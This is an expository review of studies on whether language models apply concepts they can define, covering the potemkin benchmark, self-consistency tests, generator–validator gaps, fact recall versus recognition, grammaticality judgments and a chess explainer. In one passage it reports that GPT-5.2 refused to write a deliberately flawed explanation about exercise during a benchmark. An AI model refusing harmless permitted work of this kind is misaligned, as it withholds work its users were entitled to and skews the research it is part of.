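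The small effect of the four extra questions is more surprising. If a model either knew everything about a concept or guessed, the four yes/no questions in the longer keystone would screen out 15 of every 16 guessers, and the figure would rise from 0.19 to about 0.79. But if a model is perfect on 15% of concepts and right 74% of the time on the rest, its chance of ten correct answers without the extra questions is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.74¹⁰, or about 0.19. Four extra questions raise that only to about 0.40, because the model will still get all four right on 30% of the concepts it hasn't mastered.

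The second picture reproduces the published figures. Other mixtures might fit them too, but any good fit must include many concepts on which models are often right but still unreliable. This weakness is hard to detect with a short exam, whether it asks for definitions or examples. An examiner needs dozens of questions on the same concept to tell a model with 74% accuracy from one with 95%.

The simulation is rough, though. It would need 14 separate questions for each concept (four classifications plus ten more), but the benchmark has only ten classification questions for each concept in literature and game theory, and about seven for each bias. The researchers must have reused questions or extrapolated from the models' accuracy.

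### The missing human baseline

Nobody knows how people would score on these questions. In a summary for general readers, Mancoridis and colleagues write that models fail simpler tasks which any human with real understanding "would handle easily". That is believable for "glow" and "leather" but much less so for a Shakespearean sonnet without pronouns. The researchers support the claim with hand-picked failures, which can't show what share of all the failures people would avoid.

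Researchers could easily design a proper baseline by recruiting people who can define each concept, giving them the same prompts under the same time limits, and calculating their potemkin rate. The models' 40% failure rate on the generation tasks would be unremarkable if these people failed 35% of them, but a human failure rate of 5% would be strong evidence that models and people differ.

The missing human baseline is a serious problem for the argument that exams work for people but not for models, because that argument compares the two. It matters less for deciding whether to trust a model to use a concept it has just defined, since a 40% failure rate on generation is a useful warning even if people would do no better.

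### Disputed labels

The labels for the psychological biases depend on judgement. For example, the survey defined naive cynicism as assuming that other people act mainly from selfish motives or hidden agendas while considering oneself fairly objective. One of the posts comes from a 19-year-old man whose girlfriend guards her phone and says little about herself. He finds this "a little sus" and worries that he isn't good enough for her. A psychologist could label the post as naive cynicism because the man suspects that she is hiding something, or reject the label because he mostly doubts himself.

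Three psychologists choosing between two options always produce a majority, even when they disagree. The researchers do not report how often the three were unanimous, which would have been a rough guide to how clear the questions were. Suppose each psychologist is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90. A flawless model would disagree with about 10% of the labels, and its potemkin rate would be 0.21. If each psychologist were right only 70% of the time, the flawless model's rate would be 0.43. The actual average was 0.69, so wrong labels could explain a good part of it but probably not all.

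The chance scaling is also less reliable here. The literary and game-theory questions have equal numbers of true and false instances, so guessing gets half of them right. The Reddit labels depended on how the psychologists voted. If they answered no to 70% of the questions, a model that always answered no would get only 30% wrong, for a benchmark score of 0.60.

Editing the posts is difficult for a different reason, because one added line can't delete what the writer has already said. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, an online collection of items and graded answers from the benchmark, includes a post by a woman whose husband won't try the cake she made for his friends. The model had to add a line making it obvious that the IKEA effect, the tendency to value something more because one made it oneself, was absent. GPT-4o added a complaint that her husband doesn't value the things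 she puts time into, which does little to rule out the effect, and the graders marked it wrong. DeepSeek-R1 failed too, but its chain of thought included the reasonable point that the effect concerns how the maker values her own work, while this woman is upset about how her husband values it. If the post doesn't clearly show the bias to begin with, it is hard to say what line would remove it.

The grading of generated examples is also in some doubt. In the main text, Mancoridis and colleagues attribute these grades to a majority of experts, but according to their appendix, six psychologists each graded the seven models' answers on two concepts. That makes 84 grades for 77 answers, so nearly all the answers can have had only one grader.

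Concepts with exact rules avoid most of these disputes. *PotARCin* (2026), a follow-up benchmark named after the potemkin paper, uses puzzles from ARC, a collection in which the solver has to infer a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Each puzzle comes with one program that generates examples of the rule and another that checks them, so answers can be judged without a vote. *PotARCin* also reverses the potemkin paper's order by starting with models that can solve a puzzle, then asking them to state the rule, repair examples that break it, and tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones.

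### Graders and prompts

The researchers graded the definitions themselves because, they say, some concepts required specialised knowledge. Lenient grading would inflate the potemkin rate by counting models that gave wrong definitions as having explained the concept. The effect can't be very large. If the researchers wrongly accepted one definition in ten and the models failed every generation task on those concepts, removing these cases would lower the potemkin rate for generation from 0.40 to (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.33. Independent graders would still have been better, especially for the literary tasks, where the researchers wrote the prompts and graded both the definitions and the results.

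Automatic grading can also be wrong. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, models had to make an asymmetric game symmetric. John and Alexa each decide whether to dress up for a first date. If their choices differ, both get −10. If both dress down, both get 5. If both dress up, John gets 2 and Alexa gets −3, which is the only asymmetry. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-VL returned payoff tables that still had the 2 and the −3, which is clearly wrong. Gemini correctly changed Alexa's −3 to 2 and left the rest alone, but the benchmark marked its answer as incorrect. Unless Gemini contradicted itself elsewhere in its answer, this looks like an error by the grading program.

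The same item is relevant to another objection, that the prompts may have left models little room to reason. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-VL answered with only a table, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 first wrote out what symmetry requires and then answered correctly. One item is weak evidence, but the pattern fits the idea that writing out a rule helps a model use it.

Some prompts discouraged models from reasoning before they answered. The editing prompts for psychology asked models to "include only the dialogue", and GPT-4o's triangle question, which was outside the benchmark, asked for "only the single number". The classification questions may have allowed more reasoning, since answers had to contain the marker "ANSWER:" and a model could have reasoned before it. The researchers dropped answers without the marker. They did not try the same questions with and without a request to reason first, so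 we can't tell from their data how many failures came from answering too quickly.

DeepSeek-R1's results are evidence that answering without reasoning first does not fully explain the gap. The model was trained to reason, and it writes a chain of thought even when the prompt asks for a one-line answer. It had the lowest classification rate of the seven models but tied with Qwen2-VL for the highest editing rate.

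### Which results survive

The psychology questions are the easiest part of the benchmark to criticize, but the main finding doesn't depend on them. Without them, the classification error falls only from 27.5% to about 25%, and the failure rate in generation rises from 40% to more than 50%.

The figures for classifying game-theory examples are probably the most trustworthy. The concepts have exact definitions, people with relevant training wrote the examples, true and false instances were equally common, and the task had no extra constraints. On concepts they had defined correctly, models misclassified about 21% of examples, with DeepSeek-R1 at 9% and Qwen2-VL at about 26%. This gap is much smaller than 0.55 suggests, but it is hard to attribute to bad labels or unreasonable tasks.

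The clearest editing failures, such as Llama's unchanged symmetry, are also still valid examples. The overall failure rate for editing is less reliable, because the program that graded most of the answers seems to have made mistakes and nobody has published a count of them. The failure rate for generation depends heavily on how hard the researchers made the prompts. It would surely have been lower with easier constraints, and there is no natural level of difficulty at which to measure it.

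Most of the differences between models are too small to be meaningful. Each model generated only one example per concept, so the standard errors are about 0.09, and GPT-4o's 0.38 is indistinguishable from Gemini's 0.41. Claude's 0.23 and Qwen2-VL's 0.62 are far enough apart to reflect a real difference on these prompts. The published standard errors for editing, about 0.05, are probably too small because the calculation treats ten edits of the same game-theory concept as independent, although a model that misapplies a concept once is likely to do it again.

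## Models that reject their own examples and answers

A model that defines haikus correctly but misjudges poems may have a single wrong concept of a haiku, or it may apply conflicting concepts on different occasions. If its only concept is that haikus have 5-8-5 syllables, it will write a 5-8-5 poem and then accept it as a haiku, whereas a model with conflicting concepts might reject the poem it just wrote. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by checking whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, which requires no expert labels.

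### Judging their own examples

They prompted nine models (the seven in their benchmark plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) to write five true and five false instances of each of the 32 concepts, 2,880 in all. In a separate query, they then gave each example back to the model that wrote it and prompted the model to classify whether it was an instance of the concept.

The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. Doubling this rate to correct for guessing gives an incoherence score of 0.22. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o produced about 60% of the contradictions, and on game theory Claude contradicted itself slightly more than half the time. The other seven models had an average score of 0.11, or about one contradiction in 18 examples.

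Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting ideas of the same concept. That is plausible for Claude and GPT-4o, but the evidence is weaker for the other models. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 23.5% of the benchmark's examples but disagreed with only 2% of its own. Llama 3.3 never disagreed with its own examples of psychological biases but disagreed with 31% of the psychologists' labels. Both models may have consistent ideas that differ from the experts', or their own examples may have been easier to classify, since a model can write a textbook case of the sunk cost fallacy and real Reddit posts are rarely so clear.

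A model's disagreement with its own answer also doesn't prove that it has conflicting ideas of a concept. In the cat poem, GPT-4o supplied "soft" and then correctly answered that it doesn't rhyme with "out". A model with one correct idea of rhyme could do the same if it made a mistake while writing but evaluated the rhyme correctly afterwards.

### Grading their own answers

The researchers' other automated test starts from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model gets one right, it writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and then grades each answer in a fresh query. Since some models might mark every answer correct, the researchers also had each model insert a subtle error into its answer and grade the altered version, which it should mark wrong.

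For example, Claude correctly stated that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about someone at a family reunion who says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." Claude answered that the speaker and the listener were third cousins, but wrongly rejected this answer when grading it. The answer was right because the brothers are their great-grandfathers, so the speaker and the listener share great-great-grandparents.

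Across the nine models, 31% of grades were wrong, assuming the models had answered and altered their answers as asked. Mancoridis and colleagues double this to 62% and call it a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and either error shows a misunderstanding. The test also doesn't count wrong answers that the model approves, so the true rate should be higher.

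This argument fails because a disagreement can arise without any misunderstanding. The question may be ambiguous. Some English speakers count "fire" as one syllable and others as two, so a model could reasonably accept a haiku containing it in one query and reject it in the next. The researchers noticed no questions that strayed from the concept, but a question can be on topic and still be ambiguous. The grading was also strict. The researchers told models in the prompt to pass an answer only if it was "completely correct", including the reasoning, so an otherwise good explanation would fail because of an arithmetic slip.

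The test also records a disagreement when a model tries to insert an error into an answer, leaves it correct, and then rightly approves it. A model that approves everything or rejects everything will be wrong about half of the answers, which gives it a score of 1. Gemini's 0.86 and the 0.82 of both Llama and Qwen2-VL are close to that. They may largely reflect a habit of approving or rejecting, but it's impossible to tell because the published scores combine wrong approvals with wrong rejections.

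*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, asks why some models do well on incoherence but badly on this test. Gemini scored 0.09 for incoherence and 0.86 on this test, while Claude scored 0.61 and 0.36. A tendency to approve might also explain this difference. The tests use different prompts and material, so the tendency could matter much more in one than in the other.

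One correct answer to a multiple-choice question is also weak evidence that a model understands the concept. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time. The model is then prompted to write new questions that test whether someone "truly understands" the concept, and these may be harder than the original. Many people could answer the question about second cousins correctly and still get the one about the family reunion wrong.

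Even if every disagreement revealed a misunderstanding, the lower bound would be 0.31. Doubling that figure allows for lucky guesses and may give a reasonable estimate, but a lower bound can include only observed errors. The 31% is better evidence that these models graded their own work unreliably than that they misunderstood the concepts.

Reading the graders' reasons would help sort the disagreements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes such a check, in which GPT-4o labels whether a model's written explanation supports or contradicts its verdict on a piece of code.

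### The generator–validator test

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) use this example to introduce an earlier test of the same kind in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They call a model a generator when it produces an answer and a validator when it checks one.

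If consistency were measured by how often the validator approves the generator's answer, a model could get a perfect score by approving everything. So for some tasks, the generator was prompted for both correct and incorrect answers. The model is consistent when the validator approves an answer that was meant to be correct or rejects one that was meant to be incorrect. For other tasks, the validator chose between two options in random order. In both cases, a model that ignores the content scores about 50%.

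| Task | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | What is 89541 − 9374? | 67.7% | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Planned arithmetic | Change one number in 4×19 + 3×11 to make the total 52 | 66.0% | 62.0% | 50.2% |
| Conflicting instructions | Write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as a gun-control advocate | 79.6% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| Trivia | What is Bruce Willis's real first name? | 89.6% | 95.3% | 79.9% |
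| Style | Make "The economy is bad" more humorous | 92.6% | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Harmful questions | Reply harmlessly to a question about how to speed up global warming | – | – | 51.6% |
| Average | | 79.1% | 75.8% | 59.9% |

The researchers left out the OpenAI models' results on harmful questions because those models gave the same stock reply every time. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, averaged 77.0%. GPT-4 was the most consistent on trivia and style but scored barely above chance on conflicting instructions.

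Li and colleagues note that a model can be consistent while both its answer and its check are wrong. This probably happened often in their tests. Alpaca-30B was consistent on 79.9% of the trivia questions but answered only about 66% correctly. If both figures cover the same questions, it accepted its own wrong answer at least 14% of the time, though the marking required an exact match and may have marked some correct answers wrong.

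Their test covers only the answers that a model gives. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter test, which compares how likely a model is to generate each of many candidate answers with how likely it is to approve that answer. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, was most likely to complete "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. It also answered yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, though it was unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal".

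The olives are a real contradiction, but the poodle probably isn't, because people normally call a poodle a dog. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, make a similar point about noble gases. Helium and oganesson are both correct examples, but a sensible speaker wouldn't name them equally often. To correct for this, they take an answer's log probability under a prompt for a correct answer and subtract its log probability under a prompt for an incorrect one. A rare word is unlikely under both prompts, so its rarity mostly cancels out.

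### The consistency dilemma

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) extended the incoherence test to ten models. One was GPT-4o again, but most were newer, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They define conceptual self-consistency as how often a model applies a concept the same way when it produces something and when it evaluates the result. (An unrelated method of sampling several answers and taking a vote is also called self-consistency.) They collected 3,951 results on 491 concepts, which the models identified in questions from five benchmarks.

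Their twelve tests fall into three families. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, and then solves it. For example, it might change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" so that "none of the above" is right. In the other two families, the model answers yes or no. Rationale tests cover an answer and the reasoning behind it, while ontological tests cover examples and properties of a concept.

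| Family | What the model writes and then has to recognise | Agreement | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | A right answer with right reasoning | 83% | 0.66 |
| Rationale | A right answer with wrong reasoning | 79% | 0.58 |
| Rationale | A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 90% | 0.79 |
| Rationale | A right answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% | −0.08 |
| Ontological | A valid example | 94% | 0.89 |
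| Ontological | An invalid example | 83% | 0.67 |
| Ontological | An example with attributes it has | 89% | 0.78 |
| Ontological | An example with at least one attribute it lacks | 96% | 0.91 |
| Ontological | A list of valid examples | 80% | 0.60 |
| Ontological | A list of properties the concept reliably has | 89% | 0.77 |

On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the reverse of the incoherence score. The tests with single valid and invalid examples are close to the original incoherence test. Their average of 0.78 corresponds to an incoherence score of 0.22, the same as in 2025. The comparison is loose, though, because the concepts were different and models now had to avoid textbook examples.

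Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded a question from the scores if the model found no single concept in it, or if it was multiple-choice and the model got the original wrong. They also excluded cases in which a model refused to write a deliberately bad explanation, as GPT-5.2 did when asked for one about exercise. When they repeated 200 of the tests five times each, about 92% of the results matched the most common result for that test, so chance variation explains little of the disagreement.

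A more serious problem is that "yes" is the consistent answer on all ten tests in the table. Even after writing an invalid example, the model is next asked whether it is invalid. A model that always said yes would score a perfect 1, a flaw that Li and colleagues had removed by randomising. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes. The models clearly didn't say yes to everything, but some of the differences between them may reflect how readily they say yes.

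The prompt for the test of incomplete reasoning includes a flawed example. In it, someone chooses 11 as the prime number among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. The prompt calls this reasoning incomplete, but it is complete, since every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3. If a model wrote a similar example and then correctly said the reasoning was not incomplete, the test would count the model as inconsistent.

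### Agreement and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig then asked whether more consistent models are safer. They used 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that chatbots had made in medical conversations. In one, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness and wondered whether it was anxiety. The model mostly discussed anxiety and mentioned emergency care only in case certain symptoms appeared, but the clinicians wanted urgent instructions straight away. For 49 medical concepts, such as triage and seizure management, the researchers measured how often each model repeated these mistakes.

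More consistent models repeated more known errors. Among models equally accurate on medical exam questions, a self-consistency score 0.2 higher was associated with roughly 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake (a logit coefficient of 1.116, *p* = 0.036). Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, because people want a model to be consistent, applying concepts in the same way when it writes and when it checks.

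The evidence for the dilemma is fairly weak. There were 440 combinations of model and concept, but the pattern appeared only when comparing the roughly nine models with each other. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (0.147, *p* = 0.66). With so few models, another difference between them could explain the pattern. The result also depends heavily on the flawed test of incomplete reasoning. Without that test, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.236) after accounting for correlation between results from the same model.

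The study also measured whether models repeat mistakes, which is different from whether they approve their own mistakes when checking them. Still, agreement between a model's answers and its checks could make checking less useful. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and also judges 80% of answers correctly, with its errors in checking independent of its errors in answering. Of all its answers, it will approve 64% that are correct and 4% that are wrong, so about 94% of the answers it approves will be correct. If the same misconceptions instead affect both its answers and its checks, so that it approves everything it writes, it will be perfectly consistent, but only 80% of the answers it approves will be correct.

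A critical model could also have a low consistency score for a good reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 61% of its own lists of true attributes but caught every list that contained a false one. It may have been too strict, or it may have noticed real errors in the lists it had meant to be true. Only checking those lists against the facts could settle this. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train models to be self-consistent, but would combine this with training on known correct answers, because a model could otherwise be consistent trivially, for example by giving the same answer to every question.

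## Text and grammar that models produce better than they judge

People usually have to understand a kind of writing before they can do it at an expert level. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models don't have to, because training rewards them for reproducing expert text and encourages understanding only where it helps them do that. For example, a model might write a correct answer and then reject it.

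Their hypothesis compares models with people:

*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⟹ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > *ε*

Here *g* measures how well a person or model generates answers for a task *t*, *u* measures how well they do on a test of understanding it, and *ε* is a difference large enough to matter, whose size the researchers don't specify. If a person and a model write equally good summaries, the person should be clearly better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

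Under the formula, the hypothesis can hold even if the model is better at judging summaries than at writing them. For example, it holds if the model writes a good summary 80% of the time and judges summaries correctly 90% of the time, while people who write equally well judge correctly 98% of the time.

### Testing the paradox

West and colleagues used two kinds of test. In the selective test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers to questions from 13 datasets, which covered dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. Crowd workers marked each answer as acceptable or not. The models then tried to pick the correct answer from a list. A dataset supported the hypothesis if a model matched or beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. This happened with at least one of the two models on 10 of the 13 datasets, and with both on 7.

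The human results in this comparison come from two groups. The datasets' original contributors wrote the answers, and crowd workers did the choosing. Some of the human-written answers were very short. For a question about why Austin had a drink at a bar after a rough day at work, workers compared the answer "Settle down" with a paragraph about relaxing and escaping stress. Workers often preferred GPT-4's answers because they were longer, more elegant and more informative. People trying to write a full answer might have matched GPT-4 on more datasets, and any dataset on which they beat it would no longer support the hypothesis.

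GPT-4 was tested on choosing the right summary for articles from XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. When the wrong options were summaries of other articles, it chose correctly every time. The researchers then made the wrong options subtler by replacing up to two names or other entities in an article with others from the same article and having GPT-4 summarize the altered version. Its accuracy fell to 19%, while people remained accurate.

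That score is strangely low. Guessing would get 50% right with two options and 20% with five, so unless the list of options was long, something was drawing GPT-4 towards the wrong answers. It may have been biased towards its own prose, since it had written the subtle wrong options and a person had written the right one. This is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-4 did much better on FaithDial, a dataset of conversations based on documents, where the researchers made the wrong options in the same way.

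In the interrogative test, each of two models wrote a text and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. For the XSUM dataset, the model turned a summary into an article and then chose the best summary of that article. The test used only texts that people had accepted as correct. Both models made frequent mistakes, more than people who read the same texts.

West and colleagues assumed that people could answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but they didn't test this by having people write anything. The assumption is plausible for short texts. Still, their experiment showed only that people understood the models' writing better than the models did, so it compared people and models as readers.

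The researchers also questioned GPT-4 by hand about stories it had written, looking for simple questions that it got wrong. In one story, three friends build a house after "years of saving money and sketching designs". When asked how many times Bob, the architect, had sketched the house, GPT-4 answered once, which looks like a real mistake. GPT-4 also said the story suggested that the plumbing came after the walls and roof. The researchers marked this wrong because builders normally put plumbing in before the walls, but GPT-4's reading was reasonable, since the story mentions the walls and roof before the plumbing.

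Writing under strict constraints gave the opposite result. On 13 types of task, such as writing a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the last, GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them. West and colleagues suggest that precise constraints are easy to check but hard to meet.

The researchers also tested images, but Midjourney made the pictures and other systems judged them, so those results can't show whether a system understands what it makes.

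### Recognizing facts before recalling them

Much other research has found that models recognize correct answers better than they produce them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls this the recurring finding, but distinguishes judging a given item from listing every acceptable one, which is a form of generation.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation–verification gap. A factual gap is the difference between recalling that Paris is the capital of France and recognizing that the statement is true. A computational gap arises when finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as with a sudoku. An aesthetic gap is the difference between appreciating good work and being able to make it. Most people who admire Shakespeare can't write like him, and models can likewise prefer a stronger model's writing to their own.

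Davidson and colleagues studied the factual kind by teaching invented facts to eight open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training text stated each of 150 facts in ten ways but never as a question. After each pass through the text, the researchers tested whether the models could name the cure and whether they could judge a proposed one.

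The models learned to judge the facts before they could recall them, and for a while a model could judge well above chance while recalling almost nothing. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. Further training on unrelated facts made recall collapse, while judgement declined more slowly.

They also changed some of the facts. After training on a new answer, the models gave that answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. The new text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. This suggests that a model may accept a statement partly because it is familiar, which would help explain why judging comes before recall.

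Davidson and colleagues tested commercial models for the same gap using closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models either gave the number or judged true and false versions of it. Among the largest models, the gap was 28 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 18 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These gaps do not allow for lucky guesses on the yes/no questions. Doubling the error rate for judging, as in the potemkin benchmark, corrects for them:

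| Model | Fails to produce the answer | Misjudges a statement | Misjudges, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 27% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70% | 37% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 17% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 18% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 64% | 33% | 66% |

After this correction, the average gap almost disappears. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, produced no correct answers and judged worse than chance. The correction doesn't undermine the experiments with invented facts, where models judged well above chance before they could recall anything.

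Even the commercial models have gaps that don't show up in the averages. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, so its doubled error rate for judging was 32%, compared with a 50% failure rate for recall. If two friends disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model would accept only the right claim about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one about 2% of the time, assuming the two errors are independent.

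Part of that advantage may come from the false scores, which differed from the true ones by 1 to 10 points. A rough memory of a game can be enough to reject a score that is ten points off, but the model needs an exact memory to produce the right one. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it still produced 45% of the answers, but it accepted both true and false statements more often.

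### When the findings conflict

Davidson and colleagues argue that the paradox does not contradict their results because it concerns a different class of task. A simpler reason is that the formula compares models with people, while a generation–verification gap compares two abilities of the same model. GPT-5.4 can be better at checking basketball scores than at recalling them and still be worse at checking them than a fan who recalls them as well as the model does.

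The conflict is over a stronger claim by West and colleagues, that a model's ability to generate can exceed its own ability to understand. There are individual examples of this, such as one in *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024), where GPT-4 answers a question correctly and then misjudges the same answer. But whether the claim holds depends on the task and on the wrong answers the model has to reject. For example, "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London". GPT-4 looked like a perfect judge of XSUM summaries or a terrible one depending only on which wrong options it was given.

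One way to avoid this problem is to let the model supply the options. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024), a model writes several answers to a question and then picks the best. The researchers score its choice in the same way as a randomly selected answer, so a model that chose at random would do equally well on both measures. They report that models struggled to tell their own good answers from bad ones. This comparison is fairer, but the researchers set the models to write only highly probable answers, which tend to be similar, so even a good judge may score little better than random choice.

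### The probability of a sentence

Grammar allows a closer comparison, because researchers can test production and judgment with the same sentences and the same chance level. The probability that a model assigns to a sentence is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. If "Every child has studied" gets a higher probability than "Every child have studied", the model is more likely to write the grammatical version. Researchers call this comparison of probabilities the direct method. They can also ask the model which sentence is better English. Both methods test application, since neither requires the model to state the rule.

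A grammatical sentence can have a low probability. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that correct answers share a generator's probability, so if a hundred are equally good, each can get at most 1%.

Sentences also differ in how likely people are to want to say them. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, compare sentences about one moon with sentences about several. "The moons emerge" is grammatical, but people rarely need to say it because Earth has only one moon, so a model may give it a lower probability than an ungrammatical sentence about a single moon. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and otherwise mean the same thing.

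Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared measuring the probabilities a model assigns to text with asking the model about the text in a prompt. They tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three early OpenAI models. For example, the direct method checks whether "is" or "are" is more probable after "The keys to the cabinet", while a prompt asks the model which word is most likely to come next. The direct method nearly always did best, and the two methods' results matched less well as the prompt became less like ordinary text prediction.

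Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test does not prove that a model lacks a grammatical rule. They suggest treating sentence probabilities as a model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that people can correct a grammatical slip if they have more time, but a model cannot use extra time, so its errors show gaps in its competence. That argument is weaker for models that can write a chain of thought, because they can use extra time.

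Later work casts doubt on the idea that a prompted answer is just an imperfect report of the model's probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of English sentences, both by prompting them and by comparing the probabilities they gave each sentence. Both methods were fairly accurate, though prompting worked better for the larger models and comparing probabilities worked better for the smaller ones. But the two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters because two methods that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs even if their errors were unrelated.

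Song and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no sign of this. The answers show knowledge of grammar, but they don't seem to be based on access to the model's own probabilities.

### The inarticulate gap in 101 languages

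Chen and Jumelet extended the comparison to 101 languages in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (October 2026). They used 121,305 minimal pairs that test agreement, such as whether a verb matches its subject in number. They defined the inarticulate gap as a model's accuracy by the direct method minus its accuracy when asked which sentence is correct. The gap applies to models after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant.

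These are the results for the largest model they tested in each family, averaged equally over the languages:

| Model | Direct, before post-training | Direct, after | Asked, after | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 80.9% | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
| TinyAya | 76.7% | 74.6% | 54.8% | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 80.4% | 78.1% | 68.7% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 84.2% | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 83.5% | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2.0 |
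| Gemma 4 | 85.6% | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time with either method, so Llama 3 and TinyAya did little better than chance when asked. Their sentence probabilities reflected much more information about agreement than their answers did.

Gemma 4 is the exception because post-training lowered its direct score by more than 9 points but its score when asked by only about 2. Before post-training, it had almost no gap, scoring 85.6% by the direct method and 84.4% when asked. For instance, the original model preferred "remain" in "Many details remain to be worked out", but the post-trained model preferred "remains". Some of the drop in the direct score may come from the measurement, because Chen and Jumelet scored post-trained models on sentences in a chat format and the original models on plain text.

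The gap is clearest in languages with plenty of text on the web. In the 36 languages with the least text, post-trained models averaged 62.5% by the direct method, so they had little knowledge that their answers could fail to reflect. The direct method can also underestimate what a model knows. Adding a short cue in the same language before each sentence, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German", raised the post-trained models' average direct score from 78.3% to 80.6%. The gains were larger in languages with less text.

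This is better evidence of a gap than the tests of the Generative AI Paradox, since both methods use the same pairs and neither needs people to grade the results. But it covers only agreement. The models also had to answer immediately with "1" or "2", and Chen and Jumelet switched off the thinking mode of those that had one. Letting the models reason first might have narrowed the gap.

### Playing chess and describing the moves

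A chess program can have a similar problem with explanations. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a strong chess network, which produces no language, to a small language model. The combined system, QUEEN, recommends a move, predicts how play will continue and explains its choice. Its estimated rating was 2697, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster on the chess site Lichess and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

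GPT-5.6-Sol then graded the explanations from 1 to 5. QUEEN and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored 3.51 for considering the right moves and replies. But for correctly using chess ideas such as the fork (an attack on two pieces at once), QUEEN scored 2.76 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 3.61. QUEEN could find good lines of play without describing them well.

Bhaskar and colleagues trace this to how they trained QUEEN. In each round, QUEEN analyzed the positions after its most promising moves, and another model combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position, which QUEEN then learned from. The researchers used Stockfish, a powerful chess engine, to filter out explanations with worse moves. The filter could not catch explanations that wrongly described a good move as a fork, so such errors could pass from one round to the next.

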